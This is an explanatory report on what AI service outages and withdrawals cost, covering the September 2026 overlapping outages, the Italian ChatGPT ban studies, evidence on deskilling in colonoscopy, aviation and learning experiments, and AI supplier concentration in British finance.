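Notebookcheck found no entry in the official incident history of Microsoft's Azure cloud that day for the region that many reports blamed for the outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found no reported downtime at Amazon Web Services, Azure or Google Cloud either. The network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally.

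On the day of the failures, CircleID reported that the providers had identified no common cause. SpaceXAI then attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro. Claude's errors also began within minutes of Grok's. But Anthropic described its problem only as an infrastructure issue and did not name an outside supplier.

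A link between the Grok and Claude failures is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The evidence for a link to ChatGPT's failure is much weaker, since that began more than an hour later and OpenAI gave a different explanation, a routing error. Some users speculated that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but a routing error can occur without a surge of visitors. Sharing cloud suppliers affects how often AI companies' outages will overlap, but a firm whose three AI tools fail together loses the same work whether or not the failures share a cause.

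### What the outages cost

The available figures give little indication of how much work people lost. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that downtime can mean lost revenue, delayed decisions, breached service contracts and unhappy customers, but he did not quantify any of these.

Complaint counts are a poor substitute for measuring the harm an outage causes. Downdetector's peak for ChatGPT in the United States was more than 35,000 reports, 25 times its peak for Claude. Pulsetic, which runs its own reporting service, had the opposite ranking, with a peak of 185 reports an hour for Claude and 11 for OpenAI. Each site's count depends on who visits it. Every report also counts equally, whether it comes from a student who can't get help with an essay or a bank whose customer service has stopped.

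Providers' uptime figures cover every outage but measure only how long the service was unavailable. Over the 90 days to 4 September, OpenAI reported 99.64 percent availability for ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported 99.4 percent for the Claude website. Notebookcheck converts these figures to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. The percentages can miss partial failures. OpenAI's page reported 100 percent availability for Codex over the same period, even though the 3 September incident affected four Codex components.

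These incidents happen often enough to help firms measure their effects. OpenAI logged 36 in July 2026 and 19 in August. Most were probably too minor for customers to notice, but a firm that uses AI all day is likely to notice several interruptions a year. It can compare its output during each one with its output in similar hours when the service worked.

Suppose a software team normally finishes 40 changes in three hours. During a three-hour outage of its AI service, it finishes 30, then makes up 8 of the missing 10 over the next two days, for a net loss of 2. Two years later, it finishes only 10 during an outage of the same length and makes up 12 of the missing 30, for a net loss of 18. This ninefold rise would be strong evidence of growing dependence. The firm would also have to record which other AI services its staff used during each outage, because a team that switches from Claude to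 Gemini may show no loss at all.

### Bans and outages as natural experiments

Researchers have used sudden losses of access to estimate what AI contributes to people's work. When people choose whether to use AI, the most enthusiastic or skilled may adopt it first, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from differences between users. A ban or an outage removes access from everyone at once, regardless of skill.

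Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. Two studies measured the effect on programmers who use GitHub, a website where people store and jointly edit code. Both used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same weeks. If Italian output fell from 100 to 95 while French output rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect of the ban would be a loss of 6. The method assumes that Italian and French output would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

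*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracked more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days on either side of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became more productive. They were about 10 percent more likely to record any output in the first two working days of the ban, after which the effect shrank. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been misleading them. The paper cites a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time.

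*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, and 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent, measured by the number of new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes. Programmers also took up new programming languages 8.4 percent less. When access returned, activities that share knowledge, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6 percent.

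The studies disagree about beginners, who did better without ChatGPT in the first and lost the most productivity in the second. The second study's longer window may explain part of this, since a programmer can finish a half-written feature in the first week of a ban and get stuck on the next one in the third week. But the studies also covered different countries and used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything productive on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did. The results are therefore compatible with the effects of losing ChatGPT getting worse over time, but they don't show that this happened.

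The 6.4 percent figure is also an average over all the programmers in the sample, including any who never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of them used it and the rest were unaffected, the average user lost about 26 percent. The ban removed only one product. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as people type, still worked, as did early versions of Claude and Google's Bard. People could also still reach ChatGPT by disguising their location with a virtual private network, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that many Italians did so. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether such workarounds distorted their results and concluded that any effect was small.

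Both estimates are now largely out of date. In 2023, programmers mostly asked ChatGPT questions and copied its answers, but by 2026 agents such as Codex and Claude Code carried out whole tasks. A ban today would interrupt much more of programmers' work, though no comparable study has measured how much more.

In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading volume fell during short ChatGPT outages, and fell further for companies that had just released news. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news, but weaker evidence that the outages cost them anything, because an investor who trades an hour later may lose nothing.

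*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI products, not only ChatGPT, for either one day or two weeks. About 84 percent said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, but the study measured loneliness and social contact instead of work. It found the benefits named in its title, which an estimate of the losses from stopping AI services should subtract.

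Participants in the study had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so access was presumably worth no more than that to them. But the study excluded people who would have demanded more, and the $40 doesn't include any loss to participants' employers. A firm could use the same design to measure output by randomly assigning teams to work without AI for two weeks and counting what they finished.

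A smaller laboratory study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), did measure performance after access ended. It assigned 61 university students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT over seven days, and followed them up a month later. When students lost ChatGPT, their creativity returned to its earlier level, but their ideas remained unusually alike. A week of use is too short to show what happens after years of reliance.

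### GPS and the CrowdStrike failure

Economists have more experience estimating the cost of losing other shared systems. The best-known figure for the satellite navigation system GPS comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System* (2019), by the research institute RTI International. The report estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day on average.

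GPS had never failed for 30 days, so RTI modeled such an outage using interviews with experts in each industry. It estimated that a 30-day failure without warning would cause losses of about $30 billion. The losses could be about 50 percent higher if the outage fell in the spring planting season, because many farmers steer their machinery by GPS.

The daily figure is an average, and the first day would probably cost less than the twentieth. Mobile networks use GPS signals to keep their equipment synchronised, but many transmitters have backup clocks that stay accurate for a while. The estimate also depends heavily on how quickly people would find alternatives, since a phone company would need more than a month to install a new timing system, while a delivery driver could buy a paper map on the first morning.

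On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up, and put its loss at $500 million. An estimate based on the 78 minutes would have missed nearly all of the disruption and loss.

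Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that (roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion). The total excludes Microsoft, smaller firms and most companies outside the United States, so the worldwide loss was larger.

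Insured losses depend on policy terms as well as the damage. Many companies bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policies cap the payout. Business interruption policies also commonly have a waiting period, often eight hours or more, before cover starts. The outages of 3 September 2026 lasted less than four hours, so they could have been expensive even if insurance claims were low.

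### From outages to deliberate withdrawal

The main difference between an outage and a withdrawal is that an outage ends. People who expect the AI back this afternoon can postpone difficult work and then use the AI to clear the backlog, which they can't do if it is gone for good. For the insurer, with a fallback coverage of 50 percent, a permanent withdrawal would add 500 undecided claims every day until it hired more clerks or took on less business. The three-hour outage, which cost £300, did not reveal this growing backlog.

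An outage at one provider also leaves other AI in place. If a team can do 90 percent of its work with a rival model but only 40 percent with no AI, it would lose 10 percent of its output in an outage and 60 percent in a complete withdrawal. Even on 3 September, when three providers failed together, a programmer could still use Claude Sonnet or a model on a laptop. Ticong (2026) observed in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models helps little when several services fail at once. Dai advised businesses to use several models and to prepare fallback workflows, but only the workflows would help if a government ordered all the models off.

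In other respects, outages make withdrawal look more harmful than it would be. Outages come without warning, whereas the insurer could spend three months hiring clerks before a planned withdrawal, and a government could avoid the weeks when farmers are planting or accountants are filing tax returns. Much of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage happened because computers crashed and everything else on them stopped, not because companies lost their security software. If they had removed the software in an orderly way, they would have been more exposed to hackers, but Delta's planes would have flown. Similarly, an AI system that fails while processing payments might block payments it was not checking, which engineers could prevent by disconnecting it first.

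RTI's GPS estimate is closer to a full withdrawal than any of the AI outages, because it models the loss of a whole function everywhere for a month. However, it assumes that users get no warning and that service eventually returns. An equivalent estimate for AI would have to specify which systems stop, how much warning people get and whether they may use other models. It would also need a separate figure for fallback coverage in each industry.

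Firms could collect some of that information during ordinary outages. When a provider fails, a manager could ask a randomly chosen half of the teams to work without any AI until service returns, and let the other half switch to another model. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the firm's apparent resilience comes from being able to switch models. An outage of a few hours would show which tasks stop immediately, but not how long people could keep up the rest.

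## Can people still do the work without AI?

Few outages last long enough to show a firm's fallback coverage. Where the fallback consists of people, coverage depends on three quantities:

*f* = *nq* / *R*

*n* is the number of people qualified to do the work without AI, *q* is how much each can do unaided in a day to an acceptable standard, and *R* is the output required each day.

Suppose a benefits office has 40 caseworkers, each of whom can handle 60 cases a day without AI. When the office received 2,400 cases a day, they could handle all of them unaided. AI then makes applying easier and decisions faster, and demand grows to 4,000 cases a day. The same 40 people, with the same skills, could now handle only 60 percent of cases without AI. If only 25 of them can still work unaided, that share falls to 37.5 percent.

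Retraining the other 15 would only bring coverage back to 60 percent. To reach 100 percent, the office would also have to hire 27 more caseworkers. A growing workload can therefore make an institution dependent on AI even if no one loses any skills, and no skill test will detect that dependence.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill while using AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

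Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations unaided. The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

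A change in the patients may explain part of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon. Zhou (2025), in the American College of Gastroenterology summary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers that gap important and thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed in unmeasured ways.

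With the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is lower than their unaided rate before they had AI, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. It could also mean that the doctors had become less watchful even with the AI's help. The study can't separate these explanations.

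van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the effect "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, so they want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The unaided audit would measure the quality of the fallback directly. In a reply printed beside that letter, three of the Polish study's researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

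A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

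| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also did not measurably benefit from the AI while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

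The trials also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If they are right, a hospital that withdrew its AI would have a bad few weeks or months and then recover, rather than lose the skills permanently. Nobody has yet tracked doctors closely enough after a withdrawal to find out.

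*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a third study, in which doctors at one centre used AI for three years and their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with high detection rates improved. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may get better or worse over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, concluded that nobody has established how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts.

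### Learning with AI, then losing it

All 19 Polish doctors had learned colonoscopy long before they had AI. People who learn a job with AI may never learn to do it without AI, and most experiments address this risk.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American volunteers fraction problems online. In the larger of two experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, about half had a chatbot for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. That group solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked without AI throughout. The smaller experiment had found a gap of 17 percentage points, but it may have exaggerated the difference because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. Weak participants with a chatbot could have copied enough answers to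 stay in.

Participants who mostly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had it. Liu and colleagues caution that participants chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, so some of the decline may come from people trying less hard. In the session of about 15 minutes, the people without AI got more practice. The study is therefore better evidence that people who delegate miss out on practice than that they forget what they already knew.

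Results for other skills conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 people. Using an assistant raised their scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. In both experiments, people who stayed mentally involved, for instance by asking for explanations, learned more than those who let the AI produce the work.

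A high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues is stronger evidence because it compared two kinds of AI help. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than students who had none, but a version designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney wound while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed a control group when the guidance was off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later had better quality measures, though the study covered only six doctors.

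*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment that found no harm after AI was removed, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. But participants answered the unaided questions immediately after the task, and the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so they tested what people remembered rather than whether they could do a new task.

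A manager can't estimate how well people would work without AI from how well they work with it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask AI for help. Those who used it scored 0.22 higher during that period, on the study's scale, than they did later on their own. Those who never asked for help scored 0.15 lower during that period than they did later, because they were still improving. In an office, the people who looked most productive with AI could be the least able to do the work if it were switched off.

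These experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that such results do not establish lasting skill loss. The experiments also provide little evidence about experienced workers. The Italian ChatGPT ban remains one of the few tests of that group.

### People who would rather not

Some people who can work without AI no longer want to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers to do a randomly chosen set of their tasks with AI and the rest without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

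These developers could still work without AI but were reluctant to. But if tasks take ten times as long without AI, coverage falls as much as it would from losing nine out of ten programmers. The estimated effect was much smaller on the tasks that developers did submit. Those who had also taken part in METR's earlier study needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. If that estimate were typical, programmers without AI would still produce 82 percent as much per hour as they do with it.

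In a voluntary test of working without AI, people keep more of their hardest tasks out as they rely more on AI, so the measured loss from removing it can stay small while the real loss grows. An employer that wants a reliable figure has to choose the tasks itself. It should also record who refuses to take part, because staff who would resign rather than work without AI are not counted in the sample size (*n*).

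### How aviation keeps track of manual skill

Airlines have used autopilots for decades, and regulators check directly that pilots can fly without them. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator, and must also pass regular proficiency checks. *The enrichment paradox* notes that the Federal Aviation Administration has issued two safety alerts recommending more manual flying. Airlines do not have to follow them.

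The 90-day rule is about how often pilots practise, and the checks measure how well they fly. A hospital could copy both by requiring each doctor to do a minimum number of colonoscopies without AI every quarter and recording the detection rate in those examinations.

Regulators also have to decide which skills to test. In a simulator study cited in *The enrichment paradox*, 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, which means keeping track of where the aircraft is and what it is doing. *The enrichment paradox* also reports that pilots' motor skills lasted well. But one of the two studies it cites for this, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, has a title that says automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills", and the Polish colonoscopy researchers cite the same study as evidence of lost manual skill. Because the evidence is this unclear, it would be unwise to test only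 manual skills or only cognitive ones.

Passing a check shows that a pilot can land safely after the autopilot fails, but whether an airline could fly its whole timetable by hand for a year would also depend on how many pilots it had and how many hours they could safely work.

### Who is left to do the work?

Employers already keep records that bear on *n*, the number of qualified people, but headcount alone can miss a decline in *n*. Suppose two of the benefits office's 40 caseworkers retire each year, and the office replaces them with recruits who have only ever worked with AI. After eight years the office still has 40 caseworkers, but only 24 can work unaided, and coverage has fallen from 60 to 36 percent. If the office had hired nobody, coverage would have fallen just as far, but headcount would also have dropped to 24, making the decline visible.

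A fall in entry-level hiring is the earliest warning, because employers that stop hiring juniors will be short of experienced staff ten years later. Employers can forecast retirements from the ages of their staff. Vacancies are harder to interpret. Many unfilled posts for people who can work without AI suggest that such people are scarce, but an employer may advertise few of these posts either because it has plenty of skilled staff or because it has stopped looking for them.

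Headcount can fall without the skills being lost. A call centre worker who has moved to another customer service job could probably return to the phones after a short refresher, but a surgeon who has moved to an office job would need far longer to retrain. A better measure than headcount would be the number of people, inside or outside the firm, who have done the work without AI in the past year.

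### A model of sudden collapse

Skill may not decline at a steady rate. *The enrichment paradox* models human skill, *H*, and delegation, *D*, the share of the work that people hand over to AI. Both range from 0 to 1. Skill changes over time as follows:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part of the equation describes learning. People learn faster if they do more of the work themselves and if they already have some skill to build on. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people learn from scratch. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The parameters α and β set how fast people learn and forget.

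In a companion equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate. People who delegate lose practice, which can widen the gap between their skill and the AI's and lead them to delegate even more. In simulations of 100 people, skill stayed above 0.8 as long as *K* was below 0.8. It ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90 and at about 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply at a *K* of about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. With other model settings, the threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

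A worked example shows that recovery can be much slower than decline. If α and β are both 0.1 a year and people with a skill of 0.9 hand all their work to AI, their skill drops to 0.85 in about seven months and to 0.05 after 29 years. If the AI then disappears and people do everything themselves, they need six and a half years to regain the first 0.05 and 49 years to get back to 0.9.

This result depends on how the learning rate compares with the forgetting rate. The model's developers fitted their equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries and got 0.013 for learning and 0.004 for forgetting. With those values, the same loss takes almost twice as long as the recovery. Recovery is still slow at first, but the general claim that people lose skills faster than they regain them no longer holds.

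Nobody has observed the threshold, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. The paper estimates forgetting rates for four fields, each from a single reported decline. For colonoscopy, it takes the Polish drop at face value and calculates as if the doctors had done no unaided work for 12 weeks, although 648 of the 1,382 examinations in that period were unaided. For aviation, it treats the 38 percent of pilots who failed as a 38 percent loss of skill, but if the pass mark is 70, a pilot who slips from 72 to 69 fails after losing only 4 percent. The school data are broader, but they use internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation and do not measure anyone's use of AI.

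The threshold is also of little use as a warning. The paper estimates *K* by dividing an AI model's scores on exams and coding tests by those of human experts, capped at 1. By this measure, GPT-4 had passed the threshold by March 2023, at 0.86, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. An AI model can pass a medical exam without any doctor handing patients over to it, so a high *K* is little evidence of how much people have delegated. The practical lesson of the paper's model is that an institution should not assume that a slow decline will continue at the same rate and leave it decades.

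The simulations also suggest that regular practice helps less than the paper's headline figure implies. People who do 20 percent of their tasks without AI end up with 92 percent more skill than they otherwise would, but this is a skill level of 0.31 instead of 0.16, so they still lose most of their skill.

### When individuals cannot manage without AI

Reliance on AI can also be personal. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude on a four-level scale for this kind of reliance.

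| Level | Signs of reliance |
|---|---|
| None | AI is one tool among many, and the person functions normally without it |
| Mild | The person checks with AI out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but still copes |
| Moderate | The person has difficulty functioning without AI, brings it many problems and becomes distressed when it is unavailable |
| Severe | The person cannot function without AI |

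A study that used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 found severe reliance in more than 1 in 10,000. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, was more common, at about 1 in 300. In the cases of severe reliance, people consulted Claude before almost every action, asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages.

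These figures count conversations, not people, and rely on what users wrote. Someone who tells a chatbot that they could not get through the day without it might manage if they had to. The screening also removed purely technical conversations, so the results probably omit programmers who can no longer write code unaided. Sharma and colleagues studied whether AI distorts people's beliefs, values and actions, and they do not count every lost skill as a harm. Their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That lost skill matters in a study of withdrawal because the person would need it if GPS stopped working.

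Adding up individual ratings would not show how much an institution depends on AI. Suppose ten of the benefits office's 40 caseworkers cannot work without it, but only 1,800 cases arrive each day. The other 30 can handle them all, so coverage is 100 percent. If 4,000 cases arrived each day, the office would cover only 60 percent without AI, even if all 40 caseworkers were rated at the lowest level of dependence.

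Work also passes from one person to another, so one step can limit the whole office. If every decision needs approval from one of four supervisors, and each can check 300 a day without AI, the office can complete only 1,200 cases a day, or 30 percent of demand, however capable its caseworkers are. Interviews with the caseworkers would not reveal this limit, but it would show up in a single day without AI, when 1,200 finished cases would still be waiting for a signature by evening.

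## Does reliance on a few AI providers make switching off harder?

A benefits office that cannot work without AI can still cope with losing one AI provider if another has a suitable system and enough computing power to run it. That becomes less likely as the number of providers shrinks. Regulators therefore track provider concentration, the degree to which users rely on the same few providers. This helps them judge how hard a provider would be to replace, but it is a poor guide to whether users could do without AI altogether.

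### The layers of supply

*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mostly rented cloud services), training data, pre-trained models, and applications, such as a bank's customer chatbot. The board considers specialised chips the most concentrated layer. A few global companies also dominate cloud computing, where newcomers must invest heavily and customers find it expensive to leave. Concentration in applications varies with the use.

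How soon a failure affects users depends on where in the AI supply chain it occurs. If a cloud service fails, a bank chatbot that runs on it stops at once, but if a chipmaker stops delivering, the chips already in data centres keep working, and users notice the shortage only as demand grows and machines wear out.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

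*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

Here *s*ᵢ is supplier *i*'s share in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, though they cover competition, not outages.

Suppose three AI developers have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding the squares of the market shares, is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. If the first two developers run their models on the same cloud and the third uses another, the two clouds carry 80 and 20 percent of the market, and the index for clouds is 6,400 + 400, or 6,800. A bank that buys from the first two developers in case one fails would lose both if their shared cloud failed.

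The index also doesn't measure whether the remaining suppliers could take on the extra work. If the largest developer stops, the other two have to double their output. With 25 percent spare capacity, they can absorb only 12.5 of the missing 50 percentage points, so 37.5 percent of the market's work goes undone. If the shared cloud fails, the third developer would have to produce five times as much. With the same spare capacity, it can absorb only 5 of the missing 80 points, so 75 percent of the work goes undone. On 3 September 2026, people locked out of ChatGPT may have overloaded Gemini, which would be a small example of this problem.

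An index for the whole market doesn't show how much each customer depends on one supplier. The index would be 3,800 whether every bank split its work among the three developers in proportion to their market shares or each bank used only one of them. If the largest developer failed, every bank would lose half its AI in the first case, while in the second some banks would lose all of theirs and the rest would lose none. A customer can therefore depend completely on one supplier even when the market has several, as the Pentagon's reliance on one model showed.

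### What the Financial Stability Board would measure

South Africa's G20 presidency asked the board how regulators could monitor AI. The board surveyed its members and received 28 replies from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Its report distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a weakness itself, from proxies, which give only indirect evidence of it. For AI adoption, an inventory of a bank's AI systems is a direct indicator, while patents, job advertisements and technology spending are proxies.

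The board does not sort its indicators of dependence on outside suppliers this way. Firms would have to supply the data for most of them, but anyone can look up the relative price and performance of AI services on public leaderboards. That indicator is only a proxy for how easily a firm could change supplier, because a rival model with the same score may still take months to install.

The board groups its indicators mainly by what they would help a regulator to judge:

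| Test | Question | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Would a failure seriously impair the firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet legal duties? | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical applications from outside suppliers |
| Concentration | How much relies on one supplier, or on closely connected ones? | Number of AI services per supplier; market shares at each layer; exposure to particular countries |
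| Substitutability | How easily could the firm use another service? | Relative cost and performance; cost and time of switching; number of competitive suppliers |
| Systemic relevance | Would a failure harm many firms or the wider system? | Number of systemically important firms that use outside AI for critical operations; their share of the sector's assets |

Reliance on a service threatens the financial system when the service is critical, comes from very few suppliers and has no ready substitute. Meeting only one of these tests may not be enough. For example, if every bank used the same program to draft its staff newsletter, the market would be completely concentrated, but an outage would be harmless.

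The substitutability test assesses how easily a firm can replace one provider with another. A firm that could move from Claude to Gemini in a day would do well on it, even if none of its staff could do the work without either. To cover the withdrawal of AI altogether, regulators would have to add fallback coverage to the list. They could collect data on it along with the time needed to switch providers, which firms already have to consider in their exit plans.

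The report's case study applies the tests to generative AI. Building a large model is so expensive that a financial firm often has to either use an outside supplier's model or go without generative AI. Some suppliers now sell both models and the cloud services that run them, and several are expanding into chips. They may set prices that discourage customers from using other companies' technology, so a bank that wants a different model may have to change cloud providers too. Banks also depend on chipmakers they never deal with, because their cloud providers buy the chips. The board adds that having too many suppliers can also make a firm's systems harder to manage.

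In October 2025 the board found that financial firms apparently made only limited use of generative AI for critical functions. But regulators were poorly placed to notice if that changed. Fewer than half of those surveyed collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. The few that assessed how critical AI services were mostly relied on the firms' own judgement, and the board found little evidence that anyone was evaluating in depth how easily those services could be replaced.

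Firms also disagree about whether a bought model that their own staff have modified counts as third-party or internal. The reported share of third-party AI can therefore change without any change in dependence. Surveys generally leave out AI suppliers, and financial regulators do not supervise many of them. A firm may also use a pre-trained model without signing a contract with its developer, and a register of contracts would not list that model.

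### How concentrated is supply to British finance?

The board regards the British surveys as among the most informative public sources on this question. In 2024 the Bank of England asked firms to list their top three outside providers of cloud services, models and data. In each category, the three providers named most often received 73 percent of all mentions for cloud, 44 percent for models and 33 percent for data. In 2022 the shares were 18 percent for models, 25 percent for data and somewhat more than 73 percent for cloud. The increase for models probably reflects the spread of large language models, which few companies can afford to build.

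These percentages are shares of mentions, which can be very different from shares of work. For example, ten banks of equal size might each send 90 percent of their AI work to the same developer and 5 percent to each of two others that no other bank uses. Each bank would name three developers, so the main developer would get 10 of 30 mentions, or 33 percent, while doing 90 percent of the work. The concentration index would be 1,333 based on mentions and 8,105 based on work. The Financial Stability Board describes the British cloud figure as a share of cloud "usage", which the survey did not measure.

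Even if 44 percent were a true market share, the index could be anywhere from about 650 to 1,900. The low figure assumes that the top three companies have equal shares and all the others are tiny, and the high figure assumes that one company has nearly all of the 44 percent. For cloud services, the range is about 1,800 to 5,300. Regulators could remove this uncertainty by asking firms how they divide their spending or queries among the providers they name.

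Three suppliers held 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the 2026 survey, according to 凤凰网. The 2024 figure was 73 percent, but it covered only cloud providers, so part of the apparent rise may come from the broader category. Only 24 percent of firms in 2026 said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems well, and 81 percent relied mainly on assurances from those suppliers. A bank that doesn't understand its suppliers' systems may not realise that two of them use the same cloud.

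Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the trade association techUK believes sovereignty depends on control and choice. The concentration index measures choice at best. A bank with ten suppliers to choose from may still have no control over when any of them changes or withdraws a model.

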